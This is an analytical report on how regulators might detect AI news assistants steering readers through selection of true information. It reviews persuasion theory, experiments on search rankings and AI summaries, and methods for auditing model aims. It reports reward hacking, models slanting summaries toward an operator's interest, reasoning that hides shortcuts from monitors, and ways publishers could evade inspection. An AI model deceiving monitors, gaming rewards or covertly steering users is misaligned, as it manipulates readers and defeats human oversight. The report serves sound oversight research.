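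Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, including the later consequences of both. This opens a loophole in a rule with a fixed limit. If the limit were five points, an assistant that moved readers by a tenth of a point every morning would never come near it on any one day, but would move them eight points in eighty days. To close the loophole, the limit would have to apply to the running total.

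**A random selection** of ten stories removes the assistant's influence over the choice but keeps the influence of whoever supplied the hundred. If editors supplied fifty crime stories instead of eight, a random ten would contain five on average instead of fewer than one. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on the pool. The study compared how often recommenders offered works with content warnings, such as for gore, with how often such works appeared in each user's history. On one dataset, random selection increased users' exposure to these works the most, and a personalised recommender increased it the least. On another, random selection offered them less often than they appeared in users' histories.

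**A neutral AI.** Comparing the assistant with a neutral summary separates the effect of its choices from the effect of reading the news at all. In the example, any fair summary would have produced five of the six points by which the assistant exceeds the no-AI baseline. But a neutral summary could cover crime in proportion to its share of the day's stories, the harm it does, or what the reader has asked for. A regulator might avoid choosing among these by using the typical assistant on the market as the baseline, but if every assistant favoured crime stories, none of them would show a shift.

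Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, let users supply the baseline, such as a chronological feed or a random draw from the friends and pages they follow. An auditor runs the platform's filter and the baseline for the same hypothetical user and fails the platform if a statistical test can confidently tell the two feeds apart. If the test can't, Cen and colleagues infer that the user would make similar decisions after seeing either feed, though the auditor never observes a decision or a belief. They concede that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, that user's baseline will include them, so the platform could keep showing them.

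Their method develops an idea from *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), which considers rules requiring a filter to behave similarly for two specified sets of inputs. The inputs can also describe two different users. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) gives the example of two users who are identical except for, say, ethnicity, and examines whether the filter makes their beliefs and actions significantly different. This comparison would detect an assistant that frightened only one group of readers, but not one that frightened everyone equally.

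The last baseline, full information, is what readers would believe if they knew and had properly considered everything relevant, which is close to Tarsney's test for deception. The assistant leaves readers seven points short of this baseline, 65, but without any AI they would be thirteen points short. An operator could comply only by pushing readers further in the same direction, so the rule becomes a duty to inform. It also relies on a figure that nobody can observe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues discuss similar ideals for preferences and note that real people may be unable to reach them, and that picking one requires a value judgement.

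### "Safe shifts"

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave the first full statement of an effect-based test for software that chooses what people see. The test concerns preferences, but its structure also applies to beliefs. They want designers to predict, before release, how a recommender would change its users, and to compare that prediction with "safe shifts", meaning changes the designers already trust. They don't claim to know which changes are good, but they reason that a recommender whose effects stay close to the trusted changes probably won't do much damage.

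Carroll and colleagues propose two safe shifts. One, which they call very crude, is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" change, ideally the way a user's preferences would develop if they had access to all the content and could take it all in. No such user exists to supply data, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random recommendations. For the news assistant, the full-information and random baselines could differ widely, since ten random stories a day might never include the annual burglary figures that would move a reader to 65.

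The distance between the recommender's effect and a safe shift is

*D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]*

Here *xₜ* is the item the user chooses at step *t*, *uₜ* is the user's preferences then under the recommender, and *sₜ* is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences. *D* therefore adds up how much more the user values each chosen item than they would have under the safe shift. If a reader now values a murder story at 5 and would have valued it at 1 after months of random stories, choosing that story adds 4 to *D*.

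Opposite shifts need not cancel out in this sum. A reader who has come to like crime stories and picks them adds to *D*, and so does one who has come to like sports stories and picks those. But *D* is not strictly a distance, because it can be negative when the chosen items would have suited the other version of the person better.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences tended to drift towards those the recommender was likely to satisfy. They trained one recommender to maximise long-term engagement and another to maximise engagement only at the next step. A third pursued long-term engagement but was also rewarded when its choices suited the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under random selection. Subtracting the third column of the table from the second gives *D* for the random baseline.

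| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value to users as random selection would have left them | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Next step only | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term, scored on safe shifts | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and users came to like things they would otherwise have found worse than worthless. Including the safe shifts in the score removed more than 90% of the gap. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% compared with the unrestricted long-term recommender and under 8% compared with one that looked only one step ahead, as most deployed recommenders did at the time.

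These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody can observe directly in real people. When Carroll and colleagues estimated preferences from behaviour instead, the recommenders stayed in the same order, but *D* for the unrestricted long-term recommender was 3.53 instead of 8.58. The estimate is good enough for choosing between two designs, but an inspector using it to enforce a fixed limit of five would have passed this recommender, the worst in the table.

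Carroll and colleagues admit that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so their method will also penalise recommenders that do no harm. This could happen often with news. A reader who becomes interested in planning disputes because the assistant found good articles about them has moved away from the random baseline, and nobody is worse off. The method could also miss harmful shifts. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that people would become more polarised without the recommender, in which case the method would treat polarisation as safe. The simulation was also set up so that changing users' preferences benefited the recommender, which may not be true of every real platform.

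The 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues extends the approach to beliefs and emotions. It counts any difference from how a person would have developed without the system as influence, and compares the whole range of possible outcomes, so it would detect readers clustering at 30 and 70. The paper examines eight goals that designers might give a system whose users can change. One is to satisfy the preferences that users would have developed naturally. This can still reward unwanted influence, and it doesn't aim to help people do better than they would have alone. Another goal allows no departure from natural development, which amounts to an effect-based standard with a limit of zero. In most of the paper's examples, the best system under that goal does nothing.

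### The teaching objection

Critics can object to any effect-based standard on the grounds that an assistant cannot teach without changing beliefs. Suppose the assistant publishes the burglary figures with a clear explanation, and readers who would have been at 52 move to 65, exactly where full information would put them. Measured against the no-AI baseline, this is a shift of 13 points, more than twice the shift caused by the slanted assistant. A standard that uses this baseline would therefore treat better teaching as a worse breach.

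Using a neutral AI as the baseline helps a little, because a competent teacher shifts beliefs about as much as another competent teacher would. It doesn't help an unusually good teacher, who would still shift beliefs more than the baseline.

The size of a belief shift doesn't distinguish teaching from indoctrination, so a rule that treats them differently has to take account of something else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would never want to see such material now, but once converted he would always want it. They point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with exactly the same mathematics. For instance, Bob might be a pupil who hates the idea of studying music but would later be glad that someone had made him.

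One candidate is the evidence, with the rule counting only shifts that take people further from what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 65, the assistant has reduced readers' error from 13 points to 7 and has not broken the rule. If the evidence supports 45, the assistant has increased their error from 7 points to 13 and has broken it. The assistant, the stories and the readers are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends entirely on who decides what the evidence supports. A regulator could check beliefs about burglary against police records or a survey of victims, though these may disagree. It would have nothing comparable for beliefs about whether crime should matter more than housing in the next election.

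Even where the facts are clear, this test lets an operator choose which facts people learn. If burglary had risen in a city and car theft had fallen, an assistant could correct readers' beliefs about burglary and never mention car theft. That would bring one belief closer to the evidence and leave the other unchanged, so the operator would comply with the test. Readers might still conclude that the city was becoming more dangerous.

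A related reply excludes *rational persuasion*, which, according to Akbulut and colleagues, succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's own scrutiny. The person being persuaded, rather than the regulator, then judges the evidence. But the test now depends on how a belief changed instead of what the change was, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

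The other main reply is to count only shifts that the person would reject on reflection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues trace two versions in the literature on nudges. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. Pettigrew answers that the nudge may have changed the standards they judge by, as it would for Bob, and that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues generalise this into *unambiguous desirability*, which permits a system only if every version of the person that could result rates it at least as highly as doing nothing.

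This condition rules out Bob's conversion because the original Bob objects to it, but it rules out the music lessons for the same reason. Teaching is often most valuable to people who would have refused it, and a reader convinced that the police invent their figures may not want an assistant that explains them. Counting only the later judgement would permit the lessons, but it would also permit the conspiracy theories. Either way, whoever writes the rule has to make a value judgement about which version of a person has authority over the other, just as the evidence test requires a judgement about truth.

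Part of the difficulty goes away if people approve the teaching and not the conclusion. A reader can agree to learn about burglary without knowing whether it has risen. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone could meaningfully consent to a system's influence by asking it to help them learn more mathematics. They also suggest asking users what they want from a platform in advance, and again after they have changed. But they warn that some users' wishes conflict with the platform's interests, and that respecting other wishes may be unethical. The wording of the question also matters, because a reader who agrees to "the news that matters" has approved almost any ten stories out of the hundred.

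## Steering by selecting true information

Suppose the news assistant's publisher wants to sway readers and still pass an inspection. It can keep every story true and change only which ten appear and in what order. How easily it can do both depends on the standard the inspector applies and on how much readers know about how the assistant chooses stories.

Economists studied this problem long before AI, using lawyers and salesmen as examples rather than the publisher. In one of their examples, carefully selecting honest evidence can double how often people make a particular decision without changing their average belief.

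### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result.

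Of a hundred such defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge's belief that any one of them is guilty stays at 0.3, and she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor investigates thoroughly enough to settle every case, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He gets more convictions with a less accurate test that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone the test implicates is guilty with probability 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts all 60.

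| Investigation | Judge's belief in guilt | Average belief | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 in all 100 cases | 0.3 | 0 |
| Complete | 1 in 30 cases, 0 in 70 | 0.3 | 30 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 0.5 in 60 cases, 0 in 40 | 0.3 | 60 |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She is still right to convict each time, given what she has learned about that defendant.

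No honestly reported investigation could secure more than 60 convictions. If the judge updates her beliefs correctly, her final beliefs in guilt must average 0.3 over the hundred cases. If she convicts in a share *p* of them, her belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so the average is at least 0.5*p*. Because the average is 0.3, *p* can be at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit because the judge's belief is exactly 0.5 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits.

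The same arithmetic applies to local news. Suppose the assistant serves a hundred districts and burglary is rising in 30 of them. Readers in each district will vote for a new police tax if they think it at least 50% likely that burglary is rising there. The assistant shows an alarming page, full of burglary stories, in all 30 of those districts and in 30 where burglary is flat. It shows a quiet page in the other 40. Every story is true, because every district has some burglaries. Readers who know this policy put the chance that burglary is rising at 50% if they see the alarming page and 0% if they see the quiet one. The tax passes in 60 districts, whereas it would pass in 30 if everyone had seen the police figures.

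An inspector who tested only the average belief would find no shift, whether she compared it with no news or with full information, because the average is 30% in all three cases. To find the steering, she would have to look at the spread of beliefs, at how people voted, or at districts of one kind. In the 70 districts where burglary is flat, readers' average belief is 21%, but full information would have brought it to zero. In the other 30 districts, the average belief is too low by enough to cancel this out.

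An intent-based standard does better here, at least in theory. The prosecutor chose his test to raise the judge's belief to 0.5 in as many cases as possible. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, he intended that belief because it is his means of getting convictions, and it doesn't matter that the average belief is unchanged.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this kind of persuasion benefits the persuader whenever the audience wouldn't do what the persuader wants by default and a slight change of belief wouldn't alter its decision. Many votes and purchases meet both conditions. The persuader would gain nothing if readers' response rose in strict proportion to their belief. For example, if each reader gave the police fund a dollar for every percentage point of belief, the fund would receive the same total under all three policies.

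A regulator who counted decisions instead of measuring beliefs would miss the gradual shifts that *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* warns about. Readers whose confidence in a claim rises from 10% to 45% haven't yet changed their vote, but it would take little more to change it.

### Readers who don't know how the assistant chooses

The derivation assumes that the judge is perfectly rational and knows which test the prosecutor chose, and that the prosecutor cannot run five tests and report only the one that went well. Few people know how their news was selected.

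Suppose a city is debating a night-time curfew, and an AI assistant has a hundred articles about it, fifty for and fifty against. It shows readers eight for and two against. Readers who take these ten as a fair sample will conclude that about 80% of the coverage supports the curfew, when only half of it does. If they knew that the assistant always picks eight supporting articles, they would infer nothing from the count and could concentrate on the arguments. A random draw of ten from the hundred would include eight or more supporting articles only about one time in 22, but a reader who sees just the ten can't tell whether the assistant's selection is lopsided or the coverage is.

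A test of average belief works well on this trusting audience. If all readers make the same mistake, the average moves by 30 points, and a survey with the right question will detect the shift. The publisher can change decisions without moving the average only if readers understand its selection rule and correct for it. The simplest effect-based test is therefore weakest with the most sophisticated readers. Most real audiences are probably somewhere in between, aware that a newspaper has leanings but not of how much they affect the front page.

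### When suspicion forces disclosure

Readers might protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a biased source leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that under certain conditions this suspicion is enough to make the source disclose all the facts. In his model, a salesman earns more when the buyer orders more, and he can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them.

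Suppose that products have quality scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and that any salesman can prove his score or keep quiet. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, and everyone with a 6 or better would gain by proving it. Buyers would then assume that a silent salesman had a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would prove their scores too. By the same reasoning, those with a 3 would follow, and then those with a 2. Only a salesman with a 1 would have no reason to speak, and buyers could infer his score from his silence.

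Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. If some reports left her with a higher opinion, her opinions would be too high on average. But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's motives isn't wrong on average, so every report must leave her with the opinion the full facts would produce.

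For this to happen, the buyer must be able to tell that something is missing. In Milgrom's basic model, she can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." But if some salesmen have never had their product tested, a salesman whose product scored 3 can keep quiet and pass for one of them, so buyers can no longer treat silence as an admission. Readers of the news assistant are in the same position as these buyers. If they see no report that burglaries have fallen, the assistant may have left it out, or nobody may have written one.

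Limited attention also prevents full disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, and shows that in one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The news assistant, which has ten places for a hundred stories, closely matches this case. A rational buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that none of the hidden facts is more favourable than the least favourable one she has seen, but she still knows less than if she could read everything.

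Someone reading the news would have to know which way the publisher's selection was biased to make the same correction. If she suspected that the publisher wanted to frighten her, she could assume that the missing stories were reassuring, but if it wanted to protect the mayor, the missing stories might be the frightening ones. She would also have to know how many stories the publisher had to choose from. Ten burglary stories suggest a crime wave if the publisher picked them from twelve stories, but they suggest very little if it picked them from twelve hundred.

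A rule could supply some of this knowledge by requiring the publisher to list all hundred headlines every day. Few readers would read the list, but journalists and rival publishers could, and they would notice if it included burglary figures that never appeared among the ten. The list would be less useful if the publisher also controlled which stories got into the hundred.

### Experiments with search rankings

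The best-known experiments on this kind of steering concern search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later study in the same series, describes the 2015 research as five experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Participants chose a candidate, looked through a ranked list of web pages and then chose again. Each group was given the same pages in a different order.

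Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that the effect is real but smaller than these figures suggest. In the first experiment, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. Support for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 among the 34 people whose ranking favoured A, but support for candidate B rose only from 23 to 24 among the 34 whose ranking favoured B. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains and divided by the sum of the two starting figures, which gives 15/31, or 48%. Zweig objects to their treating this as the share of undecided voters a search engine could sway, because a real search engine would favour one candidate, and here the result would depend heavily on which one.

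The Indian experiment is closer to real conditions, because it took place just before an election and its participants knew the three candidates. The favoured candidates gained 77 votes among 2,150 participants. That is 10.6% by the original measure, but Zweig calculates that the rankings moved only between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson got the 20% in their summary by excluding people who switched away from the favoured candidate. A swing of 2% could still decide a close election, and an effect-based standard with a limit of five points would permit it.

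Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) replicated the result in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, which reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. The shift in the replication was 39.0%. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested subjects other than elections. Their 1,137 American participants had no strong views on the subject they were given, which was artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. They had up to 15 minutes to search real web pages on an imitation of Google. The number of people who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% over the starting number in the three experiments. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, a net gain of about 13% of the group. About 38% of the group noticed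 that the results were biased.

None of this shows that order alone was responsible, because in many earlier experiments the first page of results leaned to one side. People may have followed the top results or the majority of what they saw. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed 364 people with mild opinions ten search results on a subject such as bottled water or zoos, always five on each side. Some people saw the two sides mixed together, and others saw all five results for one side first. Most participants changed their minds at least slightly, but the order made no significant difference to how far their views moved. In a further analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one.

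The main test measured how much people's views changed, but not in which direction, so it could have missed a ranking that shifted everyone's views the same way without making the shifts larger. An exploratory analysis by Draws and colleagues suggests that people tended to adopt the majority view among the search results they examined.

Order may matter mostly because it determines what people read. Epstein and Li spread 30 results over five pages, so anyone who stopped after the first page had seen only the strongest material for one side. Draws and colleagues put ten results on a single page, and their participants opened the lower ones more often than searchers usually do. If this explanation is right, ranking an item low enough amounts to leaving it out. The news assistant shows only ten stories, which a reader can easily finish, so the choice of stories probably matters more than their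 order.

The order in which people receive information may matter more when it comes through different media. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same subject. Those who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who saw the search results first. An assistant that reads the news aloud before showing the headlines might have a different effect from one that shows the headlines first, even if both use the same ten stories.

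### Experiments with AI summaries

A summary can leave out whole items, and also parts of the items it covers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given subject had the same twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results, which GPT-4o had written under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

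People who read about benefits rated the product 0.375 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read about harms rated it 0.398 points lower. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts would be about 7.5 and 8 points, so both would exceed a limit of five. Harm summaries also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

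The experiment tests selection almost entirely on its own, because the summaries added nothing to what was already on the page. But some of the material contained factual errors, which Xu and colleagues pointed out to participants afterwards, so the experiment doesn't only test the selection of true information. Participants also couldn't click on the results, and because they answered the questions straight after reading, the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

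Summaries can also affect what people think others believe. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that Govers and colleagues found that AI summaries of social media discussions led users to see polarised threads as balanced. When the summaries showed what percentage of commenters agreed, people conformed more to the majority. A summary that gives each side one calm sentence might make a bitter argument look balanced without containing any false statements. An inspector who surveyed readers only about the subject of the argument would miss this effect.

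AI summaries don't always add a slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of the summary tools in browsers such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, found that the tools reduced both political bias and negative emotion in news articles. The audit examined only the texts, so it doesn't show how the summaries affected readers' emotions.

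AI systems can also be steered in this way. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that a misleading arrangement of true posts often led AI agents to accept unsupported rumours. This doesn't show that people would accept them too.

### Evading an intent-based standard

A publisher accused of trying to frighten its readers can easily give innocent reasons for selecting the true stories it ran. It can say that it included a burglary because it happened nearby, and that it dropped an article on falling crime for brevity. Suppose 40 of the day's hundred stories are newsworthy enough that nobody would question including them. There are about 848 million ways to pick ten of those 40, and the publisher can defend the most frightening ten in the same words as the calmest. The defence may be true of how the publisher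 narrowed the hundred stories to 40, but newsworthiness doesn't explain why it chose those ten from the 40.

The publisher can also give the assistant a proxy goal that doesn't mention beliefs. If the publisher rewards return visits and the assistant learns that worried readers return, an inspector could in principle still find the aim of worrying readers in the assistant. The publisher could hide that aim better by rewarding stories for urgency, as scored by software that looks only at the text. Urgent stories tend to be frightening, so readers still become worried, but their worry no longer contributes to the assistant's score. The assistant therefore has no control incentive over readers' beliefs and doesn't intend to change them. The only remaining aim is the publisher's reason for choosing that score, which the publisher need never write down.

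In practice, an operator may not need to plan even this much. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how AI models present a fixed set of facts when they are working for someone with an interest in the outcome. The study used 160 scenarios in which a person has to make a decision, such as whether to invest in a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised each set of facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then with a role in an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The instructions for the role included the institution's objective but no request to slant the summary.

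The models still mentioned nearly all the facts. The average change in balance was never more than about 0.03, on a scale where leaving out one unfavourable fact counts as 0.33. But the models moved the favourable facts earlier. The share of favourable-unfavourable pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. All twelve models also chose wording that suited the institution better. Giannouris and colleagues give the example of calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900", which leaves the figure correct.

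An inspector checking for false statements or missing facts would have passed most of these summaries, and an inspector reading the instructions would have found an ordinary business objective. The experiment may understate how much models leave out, because six facts fit easily into a short summary, whereas the news assistant has to drop ninety stories a day. But Giannouris and colleagues measured the texts, not their effect on readers, so some of these distortions may be too slight to change anyone's mind.

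People who mislead with true statements, which psychologists call *paltering*, can defend themselves by saying that the statements were true. In a 2017 study of negotiations, Rogers and colleagues found that palterers tend to focus on the truth of what they said, while the people they misled focus on the false impression. An inspector applying an intent-based standard has to establish intent despite this defence, while one applying an effect-based standard can start with the people who were misled.

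### Evading an effect-based standard

Innocent reasons do not excuse a publisher under an effect-based standard. To avoid being found in violation, the publisher has to change the effect or make it occur where nobody is measuring it.

An AI could shift readers' opinions slowly. A shift of half a point a week would be only about two points in a monthly survey, but 26 points over a year if none of it fades. If readers lose a tenth of the accumulated shift every week, it levels off at five points and so never exceeds a five-point limit. If they lose only a fiftieth, it passes that limit in the twelfth week and eventually approaches 25 points. Repetition may also strengthen the effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinion. A regulator that keeps a running total will still miss slow shifts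 if it uses each year's survey as the baseline for the next.

The publisher could also steer beliefs that the inspector doesn't ask about, since a survey might cover only fifty of the thousands of things readers have opinions about. If the publisher knows that the inspector will ask about burglary, it can keep those answers steady while changing whether readers trust the police or think young people are dangerous. The inspector could make this riskier for the publisher by changing the questions without notice, but would still have to think of the right ones. An assistant that makes its own choices may shift a belief that neither the inspector nor anyone at the publisher had thought of.

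An assistant can also steer readers by leaving out information that would have changed their beliefs. Comparing their beliefs with what they believed earlier would show no effect. Suppose readers rate the mayor's police reform at 60 out of 100 and would lower this to 40 if they learned that it had failed. If the assistant omits that news, the rating stays 20 points higher than it would have been. Comparing its readers with people who don't use the assistant would reveal the difference, as long as those people heard the news from someone else.

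These methods force the publisher to wait months for a shift it could have had in weeks, or to settle for influencing a belief it cares about less. Under an intent-based standard, a publisher with a good excuse can run the same ten stories and frighten its readers just as much. An effect-based standard is therefore harder to evade when every item is true, provided the inspector looks beyond average belief and asks about enough subjects over a long enough period.

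The advantage reverses if the inspector can see the objective itself. Suppose she finds an instruction to keep the average shift below five points while getting as many readers as possible to vote for the police tax. A publisher that follows it will pass every annual survey of average belief, but the instruction alone breaches an intent-based standard.

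## Auditing the aims of an opaque system

A publisher that wants its news assistant to frighten readers is unlikely to say so in writing, and the assistant may have learned to frighten them without anyone asking. A language model is also an *opaque system*, meaning that nobody can tell from its design or code why it produced a given output. An inspector applying an intent-based standard therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, of which there are six main kinds.

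| Evidence | What it can show | Access needed | What can make it mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective and data | Which aims would have paid off during training | The developer's training files | The system may have learned something else |
| Operator's instructions | What the publisher asked for | The instructions in use, with earlier versions | An ordinary business goal can also produce a slant |
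| Developers' records | What people wanted and foresaw | Emails, test results and staff | Nobody may have looked into the matter |
| Written reasoning | The reasons the model gives as it works | The full text of the reasoning | The model may leave reasons out |
| Internal activity | Ideas the model is using but hasn't written down | The model's internal computations | An idea can be present without being a reason |
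| Behaviour when the goal is already met | Whether the choice depends on the outcome | Repeated runs of the same version | The model may recognise the test |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how long evidence like this will remain available. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that later systems may lack, such as reasoning in text.

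### Objectives, instructions and records

If the developer rewarded the assistant for return visits, readers' worry could have raised its score, and an inspector can use the training data to check whether it did. If readers who received four crime stories came back the next morning 70% of the time, compared with 55% for readers who received one, the assistant could have learned that sending more crime stories raised its score. The inspector still couldn't tell from these figures whether the stories frightened readers or merely interested them. If the two rates were equal, the inspector would have much less reason to suspect that the assistant had learned to worry people.

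An objective is still a poor guide to what a system learned from it. In *reward hacking*, a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of runs on three common benchmarks. Some models copied solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem themselves. Someone who had read only the instructions and the scoring rule would not have expected this.

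The publisher's instructions are easier to interpret, since a request for frightening stories would prove the publisher's aim almost by itself. But an innocent instruction proves little, because the models Giannouris and colleagues tested slanted their summaries after being told only an institution's ordinary business objective.

Company records can show what people knew. Suppose the publisher surveyed its readers in March, found that the assistant had raised their worry by eight points, and changed nothing. If the standard covers oblique intent, the survey and a list of the managers who read it could be strong evidence of a breach. But records can't show what the assistant learned by itself, and a publisher that never ran a survey has no results to hand over. A rule that relies on records therefore gives companies a reason not to survey their readers, unless it also requires them to do so.

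Outside reviewers may see only what a company chooses to tell them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR examined the AI company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR expects different terms for future reviews. Under the terms of this review, an inspector auditing the news assistant would have to rely on its publisher's own account.

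### Written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a *chain of thought*. A news assistant might write that a reader comes back sooner after frightening stories, and that it should therefore lead with a story about a stabbing. Such a passage would give an inspector very strong evidence of the assistant's aim.

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's chain of thought can expose reward hacking far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. They used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. A regulator might therefore be able to check a powerful assistant with a cheaper model.

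Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its aims. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

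A rule against steering could create the same pressure. Suppose a regulator fines the publisher whenever the assistant's reasoning mentions making readers anxious. The publisher complains to the developer, which trains the next version to avoid such sentences. The crime stories may remain even after those sentences disappear. This could happen without anyone at either company wanting to hide anything, and the result could be the same if the developer simply kept whichever version led to the fewest fines.

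The regulator could reduce this pressure by treating an incriminating sentence as grounds for an investigation and requiring other evidence before it imposed a fine. It could also make developers disclose whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, because without that information an inspector can't judge how far to trust a log that contains nothing incriminating. Some pressure would remain, because companies also want to avoid investigations.

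Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a model could probably choose ten headlines from a hundred without writing anything down. The experts in AISI's study disagree about whether future systems will stop reasoning in text. If they do, inspectors will have no chain of thought to read.

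### Internal activity

As a model works, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which encode the information it is using. Researchers with access to these numbers can look for ideas that don't appear in the model's output.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for this purpose, looked for signs of reward hacking by comparing average activations across different kinds of simple, artificial coding examples. The difference between the averages gave its researchers a pattern that also accompanied reward hacking in other settings. They then built *probes*, small detectors for this pattern, which caught cases that AI monitors reading the chain of thought had missed.

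An inspector could try to build a similar probe for the idea of alarming readers, but a positive reading would be hard to interpret. An assistant that puts a murder on the front page probably represents internally that murders are frightening, whatever its reason for choosing the story. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the alarm counts as intended only if it helped make this selection better than the alternative. The inspector would come closer to testing that if she could suppress that representation and check whether the assistant still chose the same ten stories.

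Probes also find only what someone has thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together and reward them for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve much of the information in the activations.

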